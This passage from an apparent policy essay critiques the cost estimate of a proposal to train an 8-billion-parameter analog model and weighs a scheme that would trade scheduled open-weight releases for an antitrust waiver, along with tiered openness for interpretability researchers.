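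The cost estimate is also too low. Upadhyay and colleagues budget about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion parameters, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would process about 170 billion tokens in that time, while Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. Training the analog on 8 trillion tokens would take about 270,000 GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million at the same hourly price. By the proposal's own figures, this would raise the cost of the analog from 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model to between 3% and 4%. A large developer could still afford that, but the expense would no longer be trivial.

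### Scheduled releases in exchange for an antitrust waiver

American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed offering this protection in exchange for open-weight releases rather than mandating them. Developers that claimed the protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks.

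The proposal's main purpose is to compete with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, and the proposal partly attributes this to American releases being voluntary and one-off. Such releases also make it hard for researchers to plan. A group planning a three-year project can't know whether OpenAI will ever follow gpt-oss with another open model, and a published schedule would let it prepare tools in advance.

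How much the schedule would reveal about closed models depends on what counts as a "version". A smaller model with the same architecture and training data as GPT would be the best substitute academics have had. A model built separately for release would still be useful, but no more similar to GPT than the open model Kimi K3 is. Developers would have reason to prefer the separate model because they fear competitors will copy their technology. The Manhattan Institute paper concedes that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developers' intellectual property.

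The exchange also depends on whether the government can offer developers an antitrust waiver. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions only partly protect developers, which gives them a reason to bargain. But PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies, who suspect that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. A condition that benefits the public might win some of them over. Even then, a developer that didn't need the waiver would have no obligation to release anything.

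*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting, so that a developer could share a more capable model under suitable conditions. Interpretability researchers could benefit even if the public tier stayed small, provided that an intermediate tier let them inspect activations and intervene on the model as well as prompt it.
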